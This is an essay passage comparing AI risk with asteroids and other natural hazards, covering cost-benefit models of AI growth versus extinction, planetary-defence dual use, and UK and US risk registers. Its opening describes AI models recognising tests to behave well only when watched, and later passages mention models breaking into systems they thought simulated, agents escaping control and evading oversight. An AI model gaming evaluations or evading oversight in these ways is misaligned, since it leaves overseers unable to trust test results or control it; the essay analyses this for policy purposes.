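Suppose one model misbehaves in 10% of tests and its successor in 2%. If neither recognises when it is being tested, the successor misbehaves a fifth as often. But if the successor recognises 80% of its tests and behaves well in those, it still misbehaves in 10% of the rest, the same rate as the first model. A model that recognised every test and behaved well in all of them would get a perfect score however it behaved elsewhere.

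Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the misleading rate more precisely. By contrast, further observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 settled whether it would hit Earth.

The formula assumes that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, but a model that thinks it is being tested can also behave worse. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models may have been more willing to break into real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use.

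Zhuang and Bier's advice to advertise defences has limits when the defence is a test of an AI model. Some defences, such as a good lock, still work when an adversary knows about them, but a test is less informative if the model has already seen the questions. Developers can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. They can also limit what the model can access, so that they rely less on the test being accurate.

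### Germs, flood plains and ordinary accidents

Natural hazards can adapt too. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a drug that worked for decades may stop working. But bacteria adapt by trial and error, as those that happen to survive a drug leave more descendants. Unlike a person, they can't read about a new drug and prepare for it before anyone has used it. Training an AI model somewhat resembles evolution. If developers keep whichever version does best on a safety test, they may select for the ability to pass the test, even if no version ever planned to deceive them.

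Even floods, which don't adapt to defences, are more complicated than the formula suggests. The National Research Council notes in its 2010 review that better flood protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage if the levee fails. The Council thought analysts could often understand such links well enough to model them. That is much harder when an opponent is trying to exploit whatever the model leaves out.

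Many AI harms involve no adversary. A chatbot may give wrong medical advice, or a bank's software may reject good customers because of a programming error. For these harms, failure rates and event trees may work as well as they do for reactor valves. Some of the slower harms that Kasirzadeh describes, such as lost jobs, have no adversary either. An analyst therefore has to ask, for each AI hazard, whether anyone or anything would respond to the defences.

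Planners can still consider natural and deliberate harm together when there is an adversary. The 2010 committee thought DHS should not combine terrorism and natural disasters into a single score, because the result would probably be inaccurate or misleading, but it supported comparing the two qualitatively. It was also fairly optimistic about judging investments by how well they protected against both, since the same investment might help with either.

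Zhuang and Bier's model gives a further reason to favour such measures. Attackers can move to a less protected target, so strengthening many sites one by one is poor value against terrorism. This makes protection against natural disasters, or against all hazards, more attractive by comparison. For this reason, Zhuang and Bier thought that DHS might have overemphasised terrorism. In *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards*, Hausken, Bier and Zhuang (2009) later modelled a defender who has to choose between protecting against disasters, terrorism or both.

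A measure that protects against both natural hazards and AI risks may need to be designed with an attacker in mind. A hospital that buys a backup generator for storms has to keep it dry and full of fuel. If the hospital also wants it to work after an AI-assisted cyberattack, it should make sure nobody can switch the generator off through the network that was attacked.

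## What changes when the source of the risk is also useful?

To deflect an asteroid, a space agency has to pay for telescopes and spacecraft, but society gives up little or nothing else. Stopping a useful AI system also means losing its benefits. If a regulator withdraws a program that helps doctors find tumours, the program can do no more harm, but doctors will also miss some tumours that it would have found.

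A $2 billion mission that would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion from an asteroid is worth flying. If a ban on some AI system cost $2 billion to enforce and prevented the same expected loss, it would be worth having only if the system's benefits came to less than $3 billion. A regulator therefore has to estimate how useful the system is as well as how dangerous.

Officials who control exports usually call a technology dual-use if it has both civil and military uses. This differs from the distinction between benefit and harm. An army that uses AI to protect a hospital's network from hackers is putting it to a beneficial military use, while a fraudster who clones a customer's voice does harm with a civilian product. Even a nuclear weapon might do some good by deflecting an asteroid.

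An AI company can sometimes prevent harm while keeping the benefits of its product by refusing to serve fraudsters. But if a very capable system might escape its developers' control, the same use that brings the benefit also creates the danger, even when the customer means well.

### How much danger is faster growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, models a technology of this kind. AI makes consumption grow at a rate g per year, but each year of use also carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to

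c = c₀ × exp(gT)

and the chance that humanity has survived is exp(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so T really measures how intensively people use AI. A planner chooses T to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from their consumption.

One more year of AI is worth having as long as the extra growth outweighs the extra chance of losing everything. The planner should therefore stop when

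v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000. An asteroid brings no growth, so g is zero and the planner would never choose to run the risk.

The answer for AI depends on the utility function, for which Jones uses a standard form:

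u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes living better than dying. The number γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, utility rises ever more slowly but without limit. If γ is above 1, utility never exceeds ū, however much people consume.

Jones sets growth at 10% a year and the yearly risk at 1%, a figure he says he made up. The planner then keeps using AI until the value of a year of life, v(c), has risen from 6 to 10. If γ is 1, v(c) rises one-for-one with the natural logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years and carries a 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%, chance of extinction. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, v(c) is 7c − 1. Consumption then has to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of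 extinction. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2% chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the ratio g/δ falls to 5. This is below 6, so the planner should never start, whichever of these values γ takes, but nobody can estimate the risk from AI precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

People would also disagree about the gamble. The model implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more. A single planner also has no rival to worry about, unlike the teams in the race model.

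### The effect of longer lives

In a second version of the model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and Jones calculates the highest risk the planner should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

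| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because utility is already close to its ceiling. Longer lives justify far more risk, because extra years of life directly offset the years people might lose. In a simpler example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year and everyone lives for a fixed time. Doubling that time would double total wellbeing, so a planner who cared equally about all generations would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

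Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

I would be a mistake to read 91% as advice.

The model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so it counts every cure that people might have found more slowly without AI as a benefit of AI. Jones acknowledges that safety research could lower the risk and that waiting for it might be best. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause, and in its corrected calculations from August 2025, pausing is preferable in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10%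 of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. For anyone who thinks extinction is worse, the acceptable levels of risk in the table are too high.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%. With γ at 3 and no gain in lifespan, only the superforecasters' figure is acceptable. If AI halved the death rate, both would be acceptable, and so would Ord's 10%. People who agree on the chance of extinction could still disagree about whether to build AI, because they expect different medical gains from it.

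### Paying to make AI safer

Society can also keep the benefits and pay to reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI and asks how much reducing the danger is worth. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by limiting economic activity, giving up nearly 4% of GDP, the country's annual output. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than GDP per person.

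The right budget also depends on how much the money can reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, the chance of extinction is 1% over a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

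These results don't depend on valuing future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks. They prefer it to arguments about the far future, which would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

The weakest part of Jones's calculation is its estimate of how much the spending would reduce the risk, since nobody knows what spending a year's GDP on AI safety would achieve. At the baseline, the United States would spend over $4 trillion a year, and there may not be enough useful research to absorb it. The case for spending far more than nothing is therefore stronger than the case for any particular amount.

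Jones notes that the same framework could apply to asteroids. At $10 million per life, removing Ord's 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an asteroid catastrophe is worth about $10 per person, or $3.4 billion for the United States, about twice the cost of the NEO Surveyor telescope. Even a small asteroid budget can be well spent, because a telescope costs little compared with GDP and can show whether a particular object is dangerous.

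### What would a year's delay cost?

AI might also protect people from other hazards. A superintelligent AI that shared human goals could perhaps deflect asteroids, or help people settle other planets so that a disaster on Earth would not kill everyone. Delaying it would leave humanity exposed to these hazards for longer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) weighs this longer exposure against the extra time a delay would give for safety research.

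Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, accumulates as long as people remain exposed to it. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. Delaying the transition adds state risk but may make the transition safer.

McAleese estimates that a one-year delay would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 1 percentage point. Ord estimates the total risk from natural hazards at 1 in 10,000 per century, so the same delay would add about 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk. On these estimates, the reduction in AI risk is about 10,000 times the added natural risk.

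The 1 point is a rough guess. Ord put the risk from AI at 10% on the assumption that people will work hard on safety first, so McAleese reasoned that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have been more dangerous. He thought the risk might be 90% or higher with no safety research at all. He chose 50%, and supposed that steady research would bring it close to zero in about 50 years, a drop of 1 point per year. The guess could be far too high without changing the conclusion about natural risks alone, because even a thousandth of a point per year would be ten times the added natural risk.

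The usefulness of a risk's source matters more as other dangers enter the comparison. Ord puts the risks from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each per century, and the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. He puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and McAleese calculates that the risks from these and other dangerous future technologies add up to about 8%.

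| Risks counted besides AI | Added by a one-year delay | Benefit of delay divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | 0.000001% | 1,000,000 |
| All natural risks | 0.0001% | 10,000 |
| The above, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics | 0.003% | About 300 |
| The above, engineered pandemics and other future technologies | About 0.08% | About 12 |

The last row spreads the 8% evenly over a century. This is a rough approximation, because McAleese treats most of it as step risk. If AI risk started at 10% instead of 50% and took the same 50 years to disappear, a year's delay would remove only 0.2 points, or about two and a half times the risk it added. The benefit could also shrink as researchers ran out of easy problems. And if computer chips kept improving during the delay, more groups could afford to build a superintelligent AI, which might make the race worse.

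The comparison also leaves out AI's ordinary benefits, and postponing them may be the greatest harm from waiting. If AI would halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, as in Jones's more hopeful case, a year's delay would give each person an extra 0.5% chance of dying. That is 5,000 times the added natural risk. For somebody who counted only people alive today, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered AI risk by 1 percentage point, but not if it lowered it by 0.2.

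Asteroids are a poor reason to hurry the development of superintelligent AI, because people can already find them and have begun learning to deflect them without it. Morrison argued in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (2005) that impacts are unique among natural hazards because people could avoid the damage entirely. A better reason to hurry is that AI might cure diseases or help control other dangerous technologies.

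### Aiming an asteroid at Earth

Planetary defence also has a dual-use problem, because a spacecraft that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth might also be used to push another towards it. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro thought this could make the defence more dangerous than the asteroids.

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact in the next century at one in a few thousand. They thought misuse of the technology for deflecting asteroids was probably much more likely, though they had no way to calculate it. They worried about another Hitler or Stalin, a fanatic trying to end the world, or technicians who made a mistake. Their example was the asteroid 1991 OA, which nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could direct at Earth in 2070, compared with a yield of 50 megatons for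 the largest bomb ever tested.

Even the search for asteroids could help an attacker. When Sagan and Ostro wrote, astronomers knew of about 100 large objects, and only about one per century would pass close enough for somebody to redirect it toward Earth. With a nearly complete catalogue, an attacker might find a suitable one within a few years. Sagan and Ostro still supported the search because it would show whether there was any threat. They advised governments to develop deflection only after finding an asteroid on a collision course, since governments would probably have decades of warning. They gave less weight to comets from the outer solar system, which might arrive with only months of warning, because defending against those seemed unaffordable anyway.

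Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that hitting Earth with an asteroid is much harder than making one miss. Morrison calculated that a defender only has to change an asteroid's arrival time by about eight minutes. An attacker has to bring the asteroid to the right place within a similarly short window, and the defender can then push it away. An asteroid is also a slow, conspicuous weapon that works only once and may kill the attacker's own people. A country able to redirect one could build nuclear weapons more cheaply, and a group that wanted to kill everybody would probably find it easier to use a virus.

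These are good reasons to think an attack very unlikely, but natural impacts are very unlikely too. Astronomers have now found most of the large asteroids, so Ord, in *The Precipice*, puts the chance that one between 1 and 10 kilometres wide will hit Earth this century at about 1 in 120,000. A much smaller chance of misuse than before would therefore exceed the natural risk. He considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but thinks it may still be the bigger risk. Founders Pledge also discusses the political scientist Daniel Deudney's argument that the danger could grow if people settled other planets, because a colony on Mars could attack Earth without destroying its own home.

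A space mission could increase the risk of an asteroid impact even if nobody intends harm. The asteroid Apophis will pass about 38,000 kilometres from Earth's centre in 2029. Its path runs near several "keyholes", small regions of space where Earth's gravity would change its orbit so that it hits Earth later. Apophis is unlikely to pass through one, but Boley and Byers (2021), in *Precautionary Planetary Defence*, warn that a spacecraft might accidentally hit an asteroid like Apophis and knock it into a keyhole. They recommend close coordination between missions and, in extreme cases, strict limits on them. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group can give advice but cannot stop a launch.

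A defence mission can also shift danger from one country to another. As a spacecraft slowly pushes an asteroid away, the predicted impact point moves across Earth's surface, so a mission that failed halfway could destroy a country that had been safe. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) calls this the "Real Deflection Dilemma". Keeping nuclear explosives ready to deflect asteroids could also make war more likely. In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, Baum (2019) weighs this risk against the risk from asteroids and judges, with low confidence, that nuclear deflection would increase the total risk.

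Sagan and Ostro could recommend waiting to develop asteroid deflection because they thought people would lose almost nothing by it. Few people would earn a living from the technology, and nobody would go without medical treatment for lack of it. Waiting to develop AI would mean giving up much more, including income and medical treatment.

### Putting protective technologies first

Waiting is easier to accept if it applies only to dangerous technologies. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed slowing down technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it, which he called differential technological development. *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, builds on this idea and recommends changing the relative timing of technologies that affect one another's risks. It cites as a precedent government support for low-emission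 technologies, which can replace more harmful ones.

A government could apply the idea to pandemics by paying for better vaccines before tools for designing viruses become widely available. McAleese discusses a riskier way to change the order, which is to build superintelligent AI sooner so that it can help people handle other dangerous inventions. This leaves less time to make the AI safe. Slowing the other inventions would avoid this problem, but McAleese thinks the international cooperation needed may be hard to achieve.

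The proposal works best when the protective and dangerous technologies are separate. A wind turbine can replace a coal plant without making coal plants more powerful. But an AI model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Safety research that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them easier to sell and more useful to a fraudster. A developer can still control who gets access first, for instance by giving the model to the companies that maintain important software before releasing it to everyone else.

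Sagan and Ostro also proposed putting the protective step first. They wanted to search for asteroids before developing deflection, although the search would have given attackers a better catalogue to choose from. No company stood to lose customers by following this plan. But an AI company that held back a profitable model until the defences were ready would lose sales while it waited, and a less careful competitor might release a similar model first.

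## How do national risk registers treat AI?

Several governments publish a list of the emergencies they prepare for. The United Kingdom's list is a useful case because officials score floods, terrorist attacks and software failures on the same scale but cover AI in a separate document, and they have explained why.

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes how officials compile both. A lead department estimates each risk's likelihood and impact, and panels of experts under an independent chair review the estimates. The latest public edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (Cabinet Office, 2026), came out on 14 July. It contains 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios, according to its companion document, *A Guide to the 2026 National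 Risk Register* (2026).

### One grid for floods and nuclear miscalculation

Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25% and above 25%. The impact scores range from minor to catastrophic. Officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, essential services and the environment, and base the impact score on the most severe consequences.

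The scores describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials exclude highly unlikely extremes. Planners prepare for this scenario, which is much worse than a typical event. The river flooding scenario is two weeks of flooding in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill.

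The cause of a risk has no effect on its place on the grid. These risks all have an impact score of 4, or "significant":

| Likelihood | Natural hazard | Accident or failure | Deliberate act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–25% | Severe space weather | Widespread IT failure | Disruption of UK space systems |
| 1–5% | River flooding | Disruption to the gas supply | Conventional attack on infrastructure |

River flooding shares a square on the grid with a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. The grid is only meant to help planners compare how likely and how damaging risks are, so nobody is likely to conclude that these two need the same remedies.

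Scores for malicious and non-malicious risks are only roughly comparable. UK officials estimate the chance of a non-malicious risk over five years but of a malicious one over two, because malicious threats can change much faster. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, while a 10% chance over two years is about 5% a year. A cyberattack could therefore be about two and a half times as likely next year as a storm with the same score. The US National Research Council had advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single score, and the UK's different time periods only partly address that concern.

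### Where an asteroid would go

The guide's list of the most significant risks includes flooding, heatwaves, snow and severe space weather, but not asteroid impacts. The register does include exotic natural hazards. Severe space weather has been on it since 2011, according to the National Audit Office, which checks government spending.

A rough calculation shows why asteroids would rank low on likelihood. Nugent and colleagues' simulation gave a chance of about 1 in 11,000 per year that an asteroid wider than 140 metres hits Earth. Over five years that is about 0.05%, which is already in the lowest band. The UK covers only about one two-thousandth of Earth's surface, so the chance of a direct hit on the country over the same period is roughly 1 in 4 million. A risk of 1 in 600 would get the same likelihood score, because the grid doesn't distinguish between rare events and extremely rare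 ones.

A risk can also be missing from the top of the list and still get attention from specialists. The UK Space Agency's *UK boosts planetary defence capability with IAWN membership* (2025) reports that the UK joined the international network that issues asteroid warnings. Most of what the country can usefully do about asteroids happens through such cooperation, and local emergency planners can add little until astronomers find an object on a collision course.

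### Why AI is a "chronic" risk

The government divides risks into acute and chronic. An acute risk is a discrete event, such as a major fire, that needs an emergency response. A chronic risk is a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The guide's examples of chronic risks are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence".

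Officials removed chronic risks from the register in 2023. The Cabinet Office said this would make the register most usable for emergency planners, and that long-term problems needed a separate process. That is sensible, since someone planning for a flood has little use for a page about the future of the job market.

The 2023 register still described AI briefly. It warned that advances in AI could lead to harmful misinformation or make the UK economy less competitive, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. Neither is an emergency, so "chronic" was a fair label for AI as described there.

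The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said the removal made a timely and thorough assessment of chronic risks more important, and wanted it to include extreme risks and look 15 to 25 years ahead. The UK government responded in July 2025 with its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks under seven themes.

The analysis has no grid because, according to its introduction, chronic risks are so persistent and so entangled with other systems that traditional estimates of probability and impact work less well. Officials instead reviewed the evidence, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another. This approach suits AI because nobody has to invent a probability, and officials can describe slow harms that reinforce each other, like those in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk.

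Even here, AI appears alongside natural processes such as animal diseases and plant pests. But the entries are not ranked against each other, so a reader can't easily conclude that AI is slightly worse than plant pests.

One practical drawback is that AI changes faster than most of the hazards on the main register, but the government covers it in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which officials revise less often. Ministers planned to publish the next edition before the end of the current Parliament, which could run until 2029. The government has updated the main register twice since the start of 2025.

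### What the AI entry covers

The entry defines AI as machines performing cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and decision-making. It focuses on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The definition mentions significant benefits and three broad dangers: AI advancing faster than safety measures, misuse, and disruption to society and the economy.

The entry describes several kinds of harm. Biased training data can lead to unfair decisions, and attackers can insert bad data to corrupt a model's output. Criminals can use AI to commit fraud, carry out cyberattacks and produce child sexual abuse material. Automation could reduce employment and therefore income tax revenue. The entry also covers privacy, copyright, energy use and global inequality.

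A diagram connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, including organised crime and disinformation. The two acute ones are cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The weapons attacks are included because frontier AI "may be used to design bioweapons", which is the closest the entry comes to describing a global catastrophe.

The entry does not mention loss of control. The longer-term uncertainties it lists are how many jobs AI will displace and whether countries will enter an AI arms race. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked for extreme risks to be included, but the only one included for AI is in the diagram, which briefly refers to bioweapons.

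The entry does much better on two of the features that set AI apart from natural hazards. It describes misuse as something people choose to do, and it gives weight to AI's usefulness. Under the heading "additional benefits from taking action", it lists faster diagnosis, new drugs, higher tax revenues and better prediction of hazards. An entry about asteroids would have no comparable benefits to list. The heading is a little misleading, though, because most of these benefits come from AI itself and not from making it safer.

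The entry is weaker on the role of the people who build AI. Companies appear mainly as the few firms that control the market. The entry doesn't explain how a developer's decisions about training, testing or release might make an accident more or less likely.

### Three measures, and the ones left out

The entry gives three examples of mitigation:

- The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and advises officials on their risks.
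- The NHS AI Lab brought together health services, academics and technology companies.
- The Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in 2024, works with universities, intelligence agencies and industry to improve the country's defences against cyberattacks.

Only the institute deals directly with what frontier developers make. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a government written answer to Parliament from March 2026, describes the institute's work as covering cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and the ability of AI systems to act autonomously. These are closer to the catastrophes researchers discuss than any harm the entry lists. The NHS lab mostly concerns how hospitals adopt AI.

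None of the three can stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. The entry omits licensing, compulsory testing, liability, incident reporting and agreements to slow down, which one would expect for a risk that companies create.

Officials probably cited no law on AI because the UK had no general law on frontier AI in 2025. The format allows such citations, since the entry on digital platforms, a few pages earlier, cites the Online Safety Act and the Data Protection Act, and the entry on dominant technology companies cites a competition law passed in 2024. The analysis also describes its mitigations as only examples, and some are odd. For instance, the entry on dominant technology companies includes an industrial strategy that aims to produce a British technology company worth a trillion dollars.

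The British case bears on the suspicion that listing AI with natural hazards leads governments to neglect the source of AI risk. British officials took AI off the list that covers floods, gave it a separate entry and used a method designed for problems of its kind, but the measures attached to it were still mostly research and advice. One entry in one country can't settle the question, but it suggests that removing AI from a hazard list does not by itself produce controls on developers. Commercial hopes for AI, or a shortage of laws to draw on, could also keep governments from imposing such controls.

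The analysis encourages readers to plan for AI risk as they would for a storm. It suggests that organisations sort their plans under headings such as "mitigate", defined as changing something now to reduce the impact, and "adapt", which means coping with the impact. Neither makes the event less likely. In its worked example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, firms try to hire more security staff, and there are too few skilled people to meet the demand. This focus on impact is realistic for a small firm, but a government department has more options.

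### AI inside other entries

Although AI is classed as a chronic risk, the register still partly covers it. Whenever officials update the register, the department responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI contribute to that risk.

The 2026 guide uses cyberattacks as its example. AI can automate them, making them faster and more efficient and allowing less skilled people to carry them out. Defence Online (2026) attributes the growing number and sophistication of attacks partly to AI. Four of the seven risks added in July concern digital systems: cyberattacks on water infrastructure, cyberattacks on data infrastructure, accidental disruption of data infrastructure, and a general IT failure like the global outage of July 2024. Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National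 Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

The guide states that the UK takes an all-hazards approach, which makes sense for planners. A water company has to restore the supply whether a person or an AI model found the weak point in its network, and it would gain little from a separate AI entry describing the same outage.

However, this approach hides how much AI adds to the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious attack on some service was 7% and that better AI tripled it to 21%. Both probabilities would get a likelihood score of 4. If AI also tripled the likelihood of ten other entries, every score might stay the same. The grid would then not show that one technology had tripled eleven risks, which someone deciding whether to regulate AI developers would want to know.

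The omission may soon become more awkward. *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the country faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, the same period over which officials score malicious risks. The centre blamed longstanding weaknesses left by "tech on the cheap" and called for urgent investment in resilience. Such investment addresses vulnerability and would be worthwhile even if AI companies changed nothing.

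### Loss of control in another register

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's own AI risk register covered "the full spectrum", including loss of control. He did not say whether the next national register would include those scenarios, and he gave no likelihood or impact for them. The seven risks added to the national register five months later did not include loss of control.

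A few months earlier, Jarvis had been asked a similar question about climate tipping points, abrupt changes that slow warming might set off. He answered in *Climate Change* (Jarvis, 2025) that the register covers discrete events requiring an emergency response over the next two to five years. In both cases, a problem that builds up slowly can still cause a sudden disaster, and classifying the problem by its build-up may leave it unclear where the disaster belongs.

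Keeping loss of control in a specialist register is defensible. The science department employs people who understand AI models, and it can work on the source of the risk, which a county emergency planner cannot. Scoring the scenario would also require a probability that nobody knows how to estimate properly. According to the guide, the public register omits some highly sensitive areas, so the classified assessment may contain more about AI.

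The argument from uncertainty is weaker than it appears. Officials already score a nuclear miscalculation between other countries at 1 to 5%, although no such exchange has happened and the chance depends entirely on human decisions. They also score a pandemic caused by "disease X", an unknown pathogen, at 5 to 25%, though in that case they can estimate from a long history of pandemics.

The grid also requires less agreement than a precise forecast would, because each of its middle bands covers a fivefold range. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.1%, and experts put it at 12%. Spread evenly over the period, these estimates come to about 0.14% and 0.8% per five years, which would score 1 and 2 for likelihood. If all the danger fell in the first 20 years, the scores would be 2 and 3. Either way, the two groups would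 be only one square apart, and both would score the impact as catastrophic.

Loss of control is harder to classify as malicious or non-malicious. It can happen without anyone intending harm, which suggests using the five-year period for non-malicious risks. But the official reason for using two years for malicious threats is that they change quickly, and AI systems also change quickly.

### An AI emergency

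By October the government was discussing AI in terms that fit its definition of an acute risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It warned that these incidents could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Such an incident would almost certainly be a discrete event requiring an emergency response.

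Officials also said they would consider using a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight, and would look at how companies could report near misses. Near-miss reporting would improve on the 2025 list because it could reveal a dangerous pattern before anybody was hurt. Unlike floodwater, AI can also be part of the defence. The government is using frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, and two pilots had already helped to identify and fix more than a thousand of them.

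The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He promised to legislate wherever necessary, but the announcement included no power to block a release. Most of its practical detail was about defending the systems that an AI might attack.

The incidents of 2026 would give officials enough material to write an entry on AI as an acute risk. A reasonable worst case might begin with an escape like that of OpenAI's agents, continue with agents spreading through the networks of several hospitals, and end with staff working on paper for weeks. Officials could plan for that without deciding how likely AI is to cause human extinction.

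An entry like this would mainly lead to measures like those the guide recommends for other emergencies, such as backup generators, continuity plans and volunteers. These would help the hospitals, but rules for developers would still have to come from the science department and Parliament. The two registers could complement each other if each referred to the other, with the public one describing the emergency and the department's recording what companies must do to prevent it.

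## What followed when a US law grouped emerging technology with asteroids?

In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of its annual defence bill. The law groups emerging technology with natural hazards, whereas British officials keep AI off the grid they use for floods. The U.S. Code lists as examples of catastrophic threats severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies".

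The Act never mentions AI, but its wording fits AI fairly well. "Intentional or accidental" covers both misuse and failure, and "use and development" covers both the people who build a technology and their customers. After reading that phrase, it would be hard to think of emerging technology as something that simply happens to people.

Supporters wanted a common list for practical reasons. An article in Breaking Defense argued that agencies were handling these threats separately, with different priorities and budgets, and that nobody had assessed them together. The original bill would have created an interagency committee to make that joint assessment, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The final law gave the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal disaster relief.

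### An assessment, a response plan and no new powers

The Act required a report to Congress within a year, and another every ten years after that. The report had to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. For individual threats, it had to estimate likelihood and consequences separately "where reasonably feasible and credible", in the words of the U.S. Code.

The Act also requires officials to add an annex to each of the federal government's interagency emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. These needs include food, water, shelter, communications, sanitation, health services and public safety.

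The U.S. Code requires planners to assume that power, water, transport, hospitals and communications may all be out of action, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are either fighting or unable to help much for another reason. These assumptions don't specify what caused the damage, so the same plan could serve after a nuclear war or an AI-driven cyberattack.

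The Act does nothing about the sources of the threats. It gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. It calls for recommendations to Congress, but these are about assessing risk better, improving readiness and carrying out the response strategy. A Secretary who believed that a company was about to train a dangerous AI model could say so in the report, but could not use the Act to stop the company.

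The Act treated AI no worse than the other threats. It gives no one the power to dismantle warheads or close coal plants, and a law addressed to an emergency agency can be expected to deal with emergencies. Congress can also regulate AI through other laws, as the September 2026 Senate draft on blocking unsafe models would have done. But leaving out prevention mattered less for asteroids, because NASA was already working on it, while no federal agency had an equivalent job for AI when the Act passed.

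### What officials had done by late 2026

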